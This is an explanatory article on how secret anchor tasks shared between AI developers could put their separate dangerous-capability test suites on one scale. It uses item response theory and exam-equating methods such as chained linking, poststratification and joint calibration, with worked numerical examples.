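# Shared secret anchor tasks in AI developers' dangerous capability tests

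## Why developers' hazard test scores cannot be compared as they stand

Shared secret anchor tasks are test tasks that several AI developers would keep secret and include, unchanged, in their separate tests for dangerous capabilities. The idea comes from large-scale educational testing, where examiners put some of the same questions in different versions of an exam and use the answers to relate scores across versions. AI developers' scores are similarly hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and publishes its own results.

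Dangerous capability tests measure abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. A developer's capability suite is the set of tasks it uses to test a model for one such ability. A biology suite might contain multiple-choice questions about viruses, laboratory protocols with a fault to find, and long-form questions whose answers are graded by experts or another AI model. The developer runs the suite on a new model, usually before release, and publishes the results in a document called a model report or system card.

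Companies tie decisions to these results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, and Anthropic set a similar threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background. The two thresholds are worded similarly, but each company uses its own test suite to measure how close its models are to the threshold. Regulators have not changed this so far. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own measurable risk tiers, and under California's Senate Bill 53 large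 developers publish how they define and assess their own thresholds.

### Ability and difficulty in one number

The share of tasks a model solves depends on how able the model is and on how hard the tasks are. Suppose developers A and B each have a biology suite of 100 tasks. A's suite has 60 tasks that a student could answer from a textbook and 40 that require laboratory experience. B's has 20 textbook tasks and 80 laboratory tasks. Model A solves every textbook task and no laboratory task. Model B solves every textbook task and half of the laboratory tasks, so both companies publish a score of 60%.

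| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% (published) | 20% (never run) |
| Model B | 80% (never run) | 60% (published) |

Model B is clearly the more capable of the two, and the gap is wide on the laboratory tasks, which matter more for the hazard. The published scores don't show this. With a different mix of tasks, the same two scores of 60 could result from the opposite ranking or from equally capable models. Statisticians call this confounding. Each score reflects two unknown quantities, which can't be separated using the score alone.

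Even scores from the same test may not be comparable. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran it in a format where the model picks a single correct answer, and that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This difference did not appear in the easier format, perhaps because the models had reached its ceiling. Part of o3's drop from 59% to 44% may come from the questions, since OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set. A rival's model that scored 50% in the harder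 format would still look weaker than o3 at 59%, although o3 scored only 44% in that format.

### Why not give every model every task

The obvious remedy is to fill in the empty cells of the table. Researchers do this routinely with public benchmarks, the standard test sets that anyone can download. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes calibrating each benchmark on 3,467 to 4,680 models. The same models answer every part of a benchmark, so their results link the parts.

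Developers cannot run their hazard suites on each other's models. Many of the tasks are private, partly to keep them out of training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document from a group of government AI institutes, recommends private questions or answers for this purpose. A company that handed its whole suite to a competitor would lose that protection. Developers also do much of this testing before release, and they are unlikely to lend an unreleased model to a rival. Finally, a task about weaponising a pathogen, or a good answer to it, may itself be dangerous to pass around, which limits who may hold it.

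It would also be expensive for every developer to run its own model on every suite. Five developers would carry out 25 sets of tests instead of the current five, and some of those tests need human graders or participants.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that outsiders rarely know how one company's model performs on another company's test, except on public benchmarks where models already score near the maximum. For example, Anthropic tested how far Claude Opus 4 helps people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. Nobody outside could say how well OpenAI's o4-mini would do on the same test, though Ho and Berg judged the two models broadly as capable as each other. Independent testers only partly fill this gap, since they often lack access to the newest models before release. Much of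 the testing still takes place inside the companies, each with its own framework, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026).

### The anchor block

An anchor block is a compromise between separate suites and a full exchange. Each developer keeps its own tasks and model in-house and adds a small common set, perhaps 30 tasks to a suite of 300. Developers have to share only the common set, and the extra testing is modest.

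Exam boards adopted this arrangement because different groups of students sit different versions of a test on different dates. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, which linked its versions through anchor questions until its redesign in 2016. Suppose, again with invented figures, that October's students average 60% on one version and March's average 60% on another. Both groups also answer the same 20 anchor questions, and October's students get 14 right on average against 10 for March's. October's group is evidently stronger but still averaged only 60%, so its version must have been harder. Exam boards then use these results to calculate a conversion between the two scales.

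Measurement specialists call this the anchor-test design, or NEAT, for "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". A sample from one population takes test X and the anchor A, a sample from another population takes test Y and the same anchor, and the results on A give an estimate of how far the two populations differ. The empty cells of the table above are the results the first group would have had on Y and the second on X, which nobody observes. Filling them requires assuming that the relation between the anchor and the rest of a test also holds for the group that never took that test. Much of the technical difficulty of anchors comes from this assumption.

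Exam boards can also compare versions of a test without an anchor by giving them to groups of equal ability, as the ACT and the redesigned SAT do. In designs of this kind, the board hands out the versions in rotation within one large population. AI developers lack this option because each model takes its own developer's suite, not one assigned at random. Each "group" is also very small, since it consists of one model or a few versions of it, while an exam has thousands of students. An anchor for AI suites therefore cannot rely on large numbers of test-takers to average out odd results.

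Anchors can be internal or external. Internal anchors are placed among a suite's other tasks and count towards its score. The model gets the same instructions and tools for them as for the other tasks, which helps the comparison, but the developer's headline score then depends partly on tasks that someone else wrote. Testers run and score external anchors separately, so the suite's own score does not change. However, the separate run may differ from the main one, for example in how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance. Moses notes that, with either form, the quality of the link depends on how well the anchor represents the tests it connects.

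Even a good anchor would not make two companies' scores interchangeable. Testing specialists call that equating, and it requires, among other things, that both tests measure the same thing, under the same conditions and with equally high reliability. Companies that build biology suites independently, to different specifications, are unlikely to meet even the first requirement. An anchor block can still provide linking, a looser relation between the two scales that has a margin of error.

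### The overlap that already exists

Developers' suites already share some material, though nobody planned it as an anchor. Ho and Berg examined the published biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Benchmarks, by which they mean closed questions with automatic grading, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three publicly described benchmarks turned up most often:

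- VCT, the virology troubleshooting test
- parts of LAB-Bench, a set of general biology research questions from the research organisation FutureHouse
- parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in fields that include biology and chemistry

These shares are for the model reports of spring 2025. All three companies have released newer models since, and the mix in their current suites may differ.

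These benchmarks do not work as an anchor block in practice, although they are common tasks inside otherwise different suites. By June 2025 models already scored near the top of the scale on LAB-Bench and WMDP, and a task that every strong model solves cannot show which model is stronger. The question sets are also described in public, and a model trained on a question may solve it without the ability the question was meant to test.

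The developers also ran the same tests differently. Google DeepMind and OpenAI used the single-answer format of VCT for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while Anthropic used the harder format for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also rewrote ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which probably improved the test but made it different from the version its competitors used.

Public evaluation results in general have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The threshold does not account for random variation, so some of the disagreement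 may be noise. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with hazards, but the finding suggests that scores may not be comparable even when the tests share a name.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

The main response so far has been to ask developers for better documentation. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up in consultation with 23 experts, covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological misuse. Under it a developer should state:

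- which threat a test bears on, and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- how many questions the test has, in what format, and how the developer graded them, with an example question
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- average and maximum scores, with the uncertainty around them
- how human experts did on the same test, or why such a comparison would not be suitable

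If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

Reed and colleagues compared the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with the standard, which all three predate. For 16 of the 23 criteria they tallied, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, but the account of any single test usually met far fewer criteria. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving example questions and fully describing how testers elicited the model's performance.

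Government institutes are moving in a similar direction. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports agreement within the same international network that evaluators should explain their methods and report each evaluation separately. It was still an open question what information they should share. The network's 2026 guidance goes further, calling for the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever evaluators compare models. It lets prompts vary when the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

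Full compliance with the standard would prevent many errors. If OpenAI had explained what the single-answer format meant for its VCT result, readers would have known not to compare its 59% with a score from the harder version. Two perfect reports would tell readers what each suite contains and how each developer ran it, but neither model would have been measured on the other developer's tasks. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations.

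Human baselines come closest to making scores from different test suites comparable. If the same experts took two suites, their scores would show which was harder, at least for people. In practice, each test has its own sample of experts, and sometimes its own format. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, the only expert figures for VCT came from the harder format, while Gemini had taken the easier one.

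### Is anyone using a secret anchor block?

No developer, institute or standards body appears to have published an account of a secret block of tasks shared by several developers' hazard test suites. Such a block could exist unannounced, since secrecy is part of the design.

The closest existing test to a shared anchor is DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions, withheld so that models have not seen them before, and that Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best scored about 67%. Every model gets the same questions, which an outside body sets and no developer includes in its own suite. DualChem could perhaps serve as an external anchor for chemistry if someone paired each model's score on it with the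 same version's score on its developer's suite, and if its questions were similar enough to that suite's.

Academic researchers have also built anchor sets. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes one that uses a panel of reference models to define a difficulty scale, but the researchers wrote all the tasks themselves and did not link any developer's suite to them.

The British government is not about to require a shared block of secret anchor tasks either. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. It hopes to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. The American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for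 AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The companies may set up their own standards body first. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

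## How shared tasks put two test suites on one scale

Once two developers have run the same anchor tasks, their scores show which model did better on those tasks. To convert a score of 60% on one suite to the equivalent score on the other, an analyst also needs a statistical model of how ability and task difficulty together produce a score.

### The Rasch model

The simplest such model dates from 1960 and takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the chance of solving a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. The Rasch model places ability and difficulty on the same scale and uses only the difference between them. For a test-taker of ability θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is

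P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit, called a logit, above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two logits above. A gain of 0.1 logit adds about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate, but only about half a point near 95%. The same gain in ability therefore raises the score much less on an easy test than on one of middling difficulty.

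By the same formula, a success rate of P implies that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(P / (1 − P)) logits, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Take two models that each score 60% on their own developer's suite. Model 1 solves 50% of the anchors and Model 2 solves 30%. For the moment, treat all tasks within a suite as equally difficult, and all the anchors too. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the anchors' difficulty to 0. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Someone has to choose a zero point, and the shared tasks are the natural place for it.
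2. Work out the abilities from the anchor scores. Model 1 has ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and Model 2 has ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85.
3. Work out the suites' difficulties from the models' scores on their own suites. A score of 60% means that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Suite 1 therefore has a difficulty of −0.41 and suite 2 a difficulty of −1.25 (−0.847 − 0.405 before rounding).
4. Estimate the missing scores. Model 1's ability is 1.25 logits above the difficulty of suite 2, which gives 78%. Model 2's ability is 0.44 logits below the difficulty of suite 1, which gives 39%.

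| | Anchors | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 60% | 78% (estimate) |
| Model 2 | 30% | 39% (estimate) | 60% |

One of the two assumptions behind these estimates is that the gap between the models is the same on every task. In the example, Model 1's odds of success are 2.3 times Model 2's on the anchors, and the Rasch model applies that ratio to every task in both suites. If the anchors are mostly chemistry and suite 2 is mostly virology, the ratio on suite 2 may be quite different.

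The other assumption, that all tasks within a suite are equally difficult, was only for convenience, but it affects the estimated scores. Suppose that half the tasks in each suite are 2 logits easier than the suite's midpoint and half are 2 logits harder, and that both models still score 60% on their own suites. The ability gap stays at 0.85 logits, since it comes from the anchors, but the estimated scores on the other suite change from 78% and 39% to 71% and 51%. To predict scores on the other suite, an analyst therefore needs to know how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. A developer can measure this by running its model many times on each task, because the success rate gives the task's difficulty relative to the model. This fails for tasks that the model always or never solves.

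### Three methods from school testing

Exam boards can use the whole distribution of their test-takers' scores. Moses describes two main approaches that use total scores (chained linking and poststratification) and a third that uses answers to individual questions.

The earlier example of the October and March students shows how the approaches differ. The October students averaged 14 on the anchor questions and the March students averaged 10, while both groups averaged 60% on their own versions of the test. Assume that, in both groups, scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 15 points on the main test and 3 on the anchor.

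Chained linking converts a score on October's version to an anchor score, then converts the anchor score to a score on March's version:

1. In October's group, an average score of 60% on the main test corresponds to an average anchor score of 14.
2. In March's group, an anchor score of 14 is 4 points above average, or 1.33 standard deviations. The corresponding score on March's version is 1.33 standard deviations above 60%, which is 80%.
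3. A score of 60% in October is therefore equivalent to 80% in March.

Boards can also match percentile ranks instead of averages and standard deviations at each step, which allows for a curved relation between the two versions. Either way, chained linking assumes that each conversion would be the same in the other group. October's students never took March's version, so nobody can check the second conversion on them.

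Poststratification estimates how each group would have done on the version it did not take:

1. Sort March's students by anchor score and record how those with each anchor score did on March's version.
2. Reweight these results to match the mix of anchor scores in October's group. This gives an estimate of how October's students would have done on March's version.
3. Do the same in the other direction for October's version.
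4. Compare the two versions within one combined population, for which both sets of scores now exist.

If the anchor and the main test have a correlation of 0.8 in each group, an extra anchor point goes with 4 extra points on the main test rather than 5. October's students, who scored 4 points higher on the anchor, would then average 76% on March's version. A 60% in October would be equivalent to 76% in March, compared with 80% under chained linking.

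Poststratification assumes that students with the same anchor score would do equally well on a given version, whichever group they belong to. This is doubtful when the groups differ widely. An anchor score of 14 is high for March, so March's students with 14 have, on average, had some luck. October's students with 14 are average for their group, so they are probably stronger than the March students whose results stand in for theirs. The method therefore tends to understate the difference between the groups. The two methods agree if the anchor correlates perfectly with both tests, or if both groups have the same distribution of anchor scores.

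Research comparing the methods fits this reasoning. According to Moses, poststratification has smaller random errors and less error overall when the groups are similar, while chained linking is less biased and has less error overall when they are not. Methods that try to remove chance from the anchor score, such as the Levine method, can also work well with very different groups if their own assumptions hold.

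Chained linking has a modest advantage. *The Missing Data Assumptions of the Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test (NEAT)* (Sinharay and Holland, 2009) compared it with poststratification and a method based on item response theory when the missing results fitted the assumptions of only one of the three. Chained linking did somewhat better overall. *An Approach to Evaluating the Missing Data Assumptions* (Holland, Sinharay and colleagues, 2008) found that chained linking and poststratification gave quite similar predictions even where the relation between the tests was clearly curved, though chained linking was slightly more accurate. AI models from different developers may differ a good deal in ability, which favours chained linking in principle. But all this evidence comes from exams, and both chained linking and poststratification need test-takers with a spread of scores.

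Joint calibration, the third approach, uses the answers to individual questions:

1. Put all the answers in one table, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, and leave cells blank where someone did not take a question.
2. Find the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely, ignoring the blanks.
3. Because each anchor question has one difficulty for both groups, the two groups' abilities come out on the same scale.

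The worked example with two AI models is a small joint calibration. The method assumes that all the questions measure the same ability, that the formula fits, and that the anchors are equally difficult for both groups once ability is taken into account.

A board can also calibrate each version separately and then use the anchor questions to put the results on one scale. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) did this with four quarters of data from the Duolingo English Test in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. Each quarter's scale had an arbitrary zero point and unit, so the researchers used the anchors to convert between scales. They first dropped the tenth of the anchors that agreed least with the rest, repeating this up to five times. The resulting difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single calibration of all the data.

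This result suggests that separate calibrations can come close to a pooled one, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep their data in-house. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers. When the data gave too little information about a question, the researchers used a prediction based on the question's features, such as its format or content. They treat the share of questions that needed such a prediction as a sign of whether the method has enough data to work.

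### What the data cannot settle

All three methods need assumptions to fill in results that nobody observed. San Martín and González (2022), in *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, argue that the literature on equating has not recognised this as a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if enough data would determine its value. Under the anchor-test design, even unlimited data would not determine how the two groups together would score on either version, because each group takes only one version.

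The two statisticians worked out what can be concluded from the data without any assumptions. Their example is a pair of 36-question tests with 12 questions in common, which 1,655 and 1,638 people took. Suppose half of those who took the first test got 18 questions or fewer right. Among those who did not take it, the share that would have scored 18 or fewer could be anything from 0 to 100%. The share for both groups together is therefore between about 25% and 75%. The width of this range equals the proportion of people who did not take the test. Splitting the test-takers by anchor score can't narrow the ranges for both tests at once.

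Assumptions narrow the range, and the usual ones reduce it to a single number. San Martín and González also tried a weaker assumption on a Chilean university entrance exam in science. Students chose a chemistry, physics or biology version, and the versions shared 54 of their 80 questions. San Martín and González assumed that students picked the version on which they expected to do best. This narrowed the ranges but still did not give a single conversion between scores. They also object to analysts freely choosing how much weight each group gets in the combined population, as is done in poststratification, because they think the data determine those weights.

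Holland, von Davier and colleagues, who carried out earlier comparisons, accept part of this criticism. Their 2006 paper, *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification Equating Methods*, states that both methods rest on untestable assumptions, which makes it hard to conclude which is more correct.

For the two AI models, the criticism means that Model 1's predicted 78% on suite 2 comes from the Rasch model, since the data alone would allow any score from 0 to 100%. AI evaluators can check the prediction because they can run the same version of a model again at any time, whereas an exam board cannot easily bring October's students back to sit March's exam. Anyone with access to Model 1 and as few as 50 tasks from suite 2 could test the assumption directly by comparing the model's actual score with the prediction, though a developer would have to let an outsider do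 this.

### One model per suite

Exam boards estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many people. But in the worked example only one model took each suite, which greatly affects what the suites can contribute.

Neither chained linking nor poststratification works with a single model. Both depend on how scores on the suite vary with scores on the anchors, and one model provides only one pair of scores. Running the model ten times would produce slightly different scores, but their spread would reflect chance in its answers, not differences in ability.

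Joint calibration produces an answer, but only the anchor scores determine which model it rates as more able. The example has four observed scores (two on the anchors and two on the suites) and four unknowns (the two models' abilities and the two suites' difficulties). Whatever ability the anchors imply for Model 1, some difficulty for suite 1 will reproduce the 60% score on it exactly. Each suite's score is therefore used only to estimate that suite's difficulty.

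If Model 1 had scored 90% on its own suite instead of 60%, the calculation would give suite 1 a difficulty of −2.20 instead of −0.41, but Model 1's ability would still be 0 and its lead over Model 2 would still be 0.85 logits. Increasing the suite from 300 tasks to 3,000 would give a more precise estimate of the gap between Model 1's ability and suite 1's difficulty, but it would not make the lead any more certain. Estimating a separate difficulty for every task does not help either, because each new task adds its own unknown difficulty along with its answers.

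Outside information about difficulty, such as the scores of human experts who had taken both suites, would let an analyst use the models' scores to compare their abilities. The analyst could also assume that the two suites are probably about equally hard. The 60% scores would then bring the two ability estimates closer together, but only because of that assumption. Joint calibration software often includes assumptions like this, so it can return a precise-looking figure for a suite that only one model has taken.

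The position also changes when a developer has run several models on both its suite and the anchors. Together their answers show how much harder the suite is than the anchors, so the newest model's answers on the developer's own tasks now help to place it on the common scale. Under the Rasch model, with 30 anchors, 300 own tasks, success rates near 50% and K models from the same developer, the squared standard error of the newest model's ability is roughly

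4 / (30 × K) + (1 − 1/K) × 4 / 330

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance in the answers. The first term is the uncertainty about where the developer's models stand as a group relative to the anchors, and the second is the uncertainty about the newest model's place within the group. With one model, the second term disappears, the developer's own 300 tasks contribute nothing, and the standard error is 0.37 logits. It falls to 0.27 with two models, 0.19 with five and 0.16 with ten. Without those 300 tasks, it would stay at 0.37 no matter how many models the developer ran.

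Developers' own tasks appear only in the second term. They make comparisons among one developer's models more precise, but the link to other developers' models still depends entirely on the anchors. With five models, doubling developers' own tasks to 600 reduces the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.18, while doubling the anchors to 60 reduces it to 0.15.

The formula understates the error when a developer's models share the same quirks. If the developer's training data happen to cover the subject of several anchors, those anchors will be unusually easy for all five of its models, and testing more versions will repeat the error. The Rasch model may also fail across generations. If a developer has trained its newest model specifically on laboratory protocols, the older models' results will misrepresent how difficult the protocol tasks are for the new one.

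### Linking tests through models

Researchers have already linked different AI tests, using models that took several of them rather than tasks the tests share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to compare models that had never taken the same benchmark. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it.

Their formula is the Rasch formula with a slope added for each benchmark. It gives a model's average score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The worked example likewise set the anchors' difficulty to 0, but here the researchers also had to choose a unit because the slope varies.

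The data included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. The researchers dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs benchmarks to share enough models. A model with a score on only one benchmark would have the same problem as a hazard suite that only one model has taken.

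On average, the fitted formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula reproduces the scores it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting missing scores.

A better test compared the capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the two measures on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data.

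The formula's errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images. If hazard suites show the same pattern, a set of mostly coding anchors would overstate the abilities of one company's models.

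Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and low scores do not show clearly how much more capability a model would need to do well. A new, very hard hazard suite would have the same problem.

Epoch AI uses a later version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Once it qualifies, its more extreme scores count too. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no margin of error and the margins for all others are relative to them.

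The index also shows why the slope matters. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 would be expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The Rasch model would treat the two tests as identical. A developer that has run only one model on its suite cannot measure the slope. Epoch AI's method would estimate it from the slopes typical of the other benchmarks.

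The index uses average scores, as Ho and colleagues did, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They point out that with average scores, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in half would nearly double its influence on the results. Calibrating question by question avoids this.

ATLAS, the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, works question by question, using data from a public leaderboard. Calibrating thousands of questions at once would take too much computing, so the researchers divided each benchmark into separate subsets of at least 100 questions and calibrated each one. Every model had answered all the subsets, so its ability estimates on the different scales had to refer to the same ability. The researchers then put the subsets on one scale with a linear conversion that matched the averages and spreads of those estimates.

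The researchers measured how badly their statistical model fitted the answers, where values below 0.05 count as good and values up to 0.08 as acceptable. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on its five benchmarks. An earlier method, TinyBenchmarks, fitted very badly, which the researchers attribute to estimating up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models. They fitted their own formula, which has three parameters for each question (difficulty, slope and the chance of a correct guess), to answers from thousands of models. No developer could run that many models on a hazard suite, so a simple formula like the Rasch model is probably the most complex one the data could support.

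### What each developer would have to do

An anchor block therefore asks more of a developer than adding 30 tasks to the test of its newest model. At a minimum, that gives a comparison based on 30 answers from each model. To make use of its own tasks as well, a developer would have to:

- run several models, including older ones, on both the anchors and the full suite. Models that solve between 10% and 90% of the tasks are the most useful, since one that solves 5% provides only about a fifth as much information per task as one that solves half
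- rerun the older models whenever it adds tasks to the suite, because tasks that only the newest model has taken add nothing to the comparison
- record the result for each task and each model, not just the averages, and give whoever does the linking at least the number of successes for each model on the anchors and on the suite

Testing five models on 300 of a developer's own tasks and 30 anchors produces 1,650 task results, compared with 330 for one model, before any repeated runs. Developers may already do part of this work, since they sometimes test older models for comparison. OpenAI, for example, had VCT scores for both o1 and o3. Suites that rely on human graders would be much more expensive to rerun.

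Developers could also link their suites without exchanging tasks if each ran the same five publicly downloadable models on its own suite. These models would form a calibration panel, a set of models that have all taken the same tasks, and would link the suites as common models link the parts of ATLAS. Anchors would then provide a second link, and a large disagreement between the two links would be a warning that one had failed. Sinharay and Holland similarly recommend that exam boards use several methods and study the differences between the results.

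A panel of this kind works only if its models can solve some of the tasks. If every downloadable model fails every task that requires expert laboratory knowledge, the panel can show that those tasks are hard but can't measure how hard they are.

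## Which tasks can stand in for the rest of a suite

The calculations that link two suites assume that one model leads another by the same amount on the anchors as on each developer's own tasks. Whether that holds depends on which tasks are chosen as anchors. Exam boards choose anchor questions that resemble the whole test in subjects covered and average difficulty. Researchers have argued since 2006 about how close the resemblance has to be.

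### Why a poor match does not average out

Suppose two models have opposite strengths. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, Model 1 has an ability of 0.5 logits and Model 2 has −0.5. On agentic design tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps to produce a biological design, the abilities are reversed. If all tasks have a difficulty of 0, each model solves 62% of the tasks it is good at and 38% of the others. Each developer's suite has equal numbers of both kinds of task, so either model would score 50% on either suite.

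Suppose the anchors are all troubleshooting questions. Model 1 solves 62% of them and Model 2 solves 38%, which gives Model 1 a lead of one logit. Because Model 1 scored 50% on its own suite, the calculation makes that suite look hard. It also makes Model 2's suite look easy and predicts that Model 1 would score 73% there, when the true figure is 50%.

More data would not correct this. Another thousand troubleshooting anchors would only bring the prediction closer to 73%, and so would running each model more often. An exam board with 100,000 students instead of 1,000 has the same problem, because a larger sample reduces random error and leaves bias where it was. In logits, the bias is roughly

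(lead in troubleshooting − lead in design) × (share of troubleshooting in the block − share in the suite)

In the example, the bias is (1 − (−1)) × (1 − 0.5), or one logit. It disappears if Model 1's lead is the same in both skills or if the block has the same mix of tasks as the suite. Whoever writes the block can control only the second condition. Harmless tasks that stand in for hazardous ones would also have to match the suite's mix.

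The traditional rule for exams covers more than the mix of subjects. Early research recommended a "minitest", a miniature of the whole test, according to *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features* (Laukaityte and Wiberg, 2024). A minitest covers the same content with the same average and spread of difficulty, and its questions separate strong from weak test-takers about as sharply. Sykes, Hou and colleagues (2002) describe proportional representation of the whole test's content and statistics as accepted practice.

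Average difficulty matters because a model's lead may change as tasks get harder. An anchor block of textbook questions would have made models A and B from the opening example look equal, since both solved every textbook task. If the Rasch formula held perfectly, an easy block would only give a less precise answer than a harder one, but the formula leaves out factors such as lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

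### A small copy or a block of medium difficulty

Researchers disagree about how widely an anchor's questions should vary in difficulty. A full test runs from easy questions to very hard ones, and a minitest has the same range. Sinharay and Holland proposed an anchor with the same average difficulty as the full test but with most questions near the middle, which later researchers called a "miditest".

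Sinharay and Holland (2006) showed in *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test* that anchors with a smaller spread of difficulty consistently correlate more highly with the whole test than a minitest does. Specialists generally take a higher correlation as a sign of a better link. But when Sinharay and Holland compared the links themselves in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (2006), the narrower anchors seemed to do only as well as a minitest, in both bias and random error.

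An examiner learns most from a question when the test-taker's ability is close to its difficulty. A minitest includes some questions that nearly everyone gets right and some that nearly everyone gets wrong, and these reveal little about most people. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* derives, under several item response models, that a medium-difficulty anchor correlates best with the full test.

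In most later studies, the narrower anchor, the miditest, did no harm. *Test Score Equating Using a Mini-Version Anchor and a Midi Anchor* (2011) compared both kinds of anchor in a real SAT administration, and the minitest did not always produce the more accurate conversion. *Equating With Miditests Using IRT* (Fitzpatrick and Skorupski, 2016) simulated internal anchors with four methods based on item response theory, varying the average and spread of ability in one group. Miditests did about as well as minitests in most conditions.

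The main objection came from Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith, who found in 2016 that a miditest does not generally have the highest correlation with the whole test. Sinharay replied in *On the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating* (2018). According to Laukaityte and Wiberg, he showed that both kinds of anchor could be useful, since some of the situations his critics had described were unrealistic.

Laukaityte and Wiberg then ran their own simulations, modelled on the Swedish university admission test. Each simulated test had 80 questions, each anchor had 40, and each group had 2,000 people. They repeated each of 23 scenarios 500 times. When the two groups were equally able, an anchor with easier or more widely spread difficulties than the test increased the bias of chained linking and poststratification, and a harder anchor gave the least bias. When one group was half a standard deviation more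 able, a wide spread gave the largest bias for two of the three methods they tried, while chained linking did worst with the harder anchor. On real Swedish data, the conversions differed only slightly between anchors.

All this supports some freedom over the spread of difficulty. It gives no such freedom over content, which Laukaityte and Wiberg did not vary.

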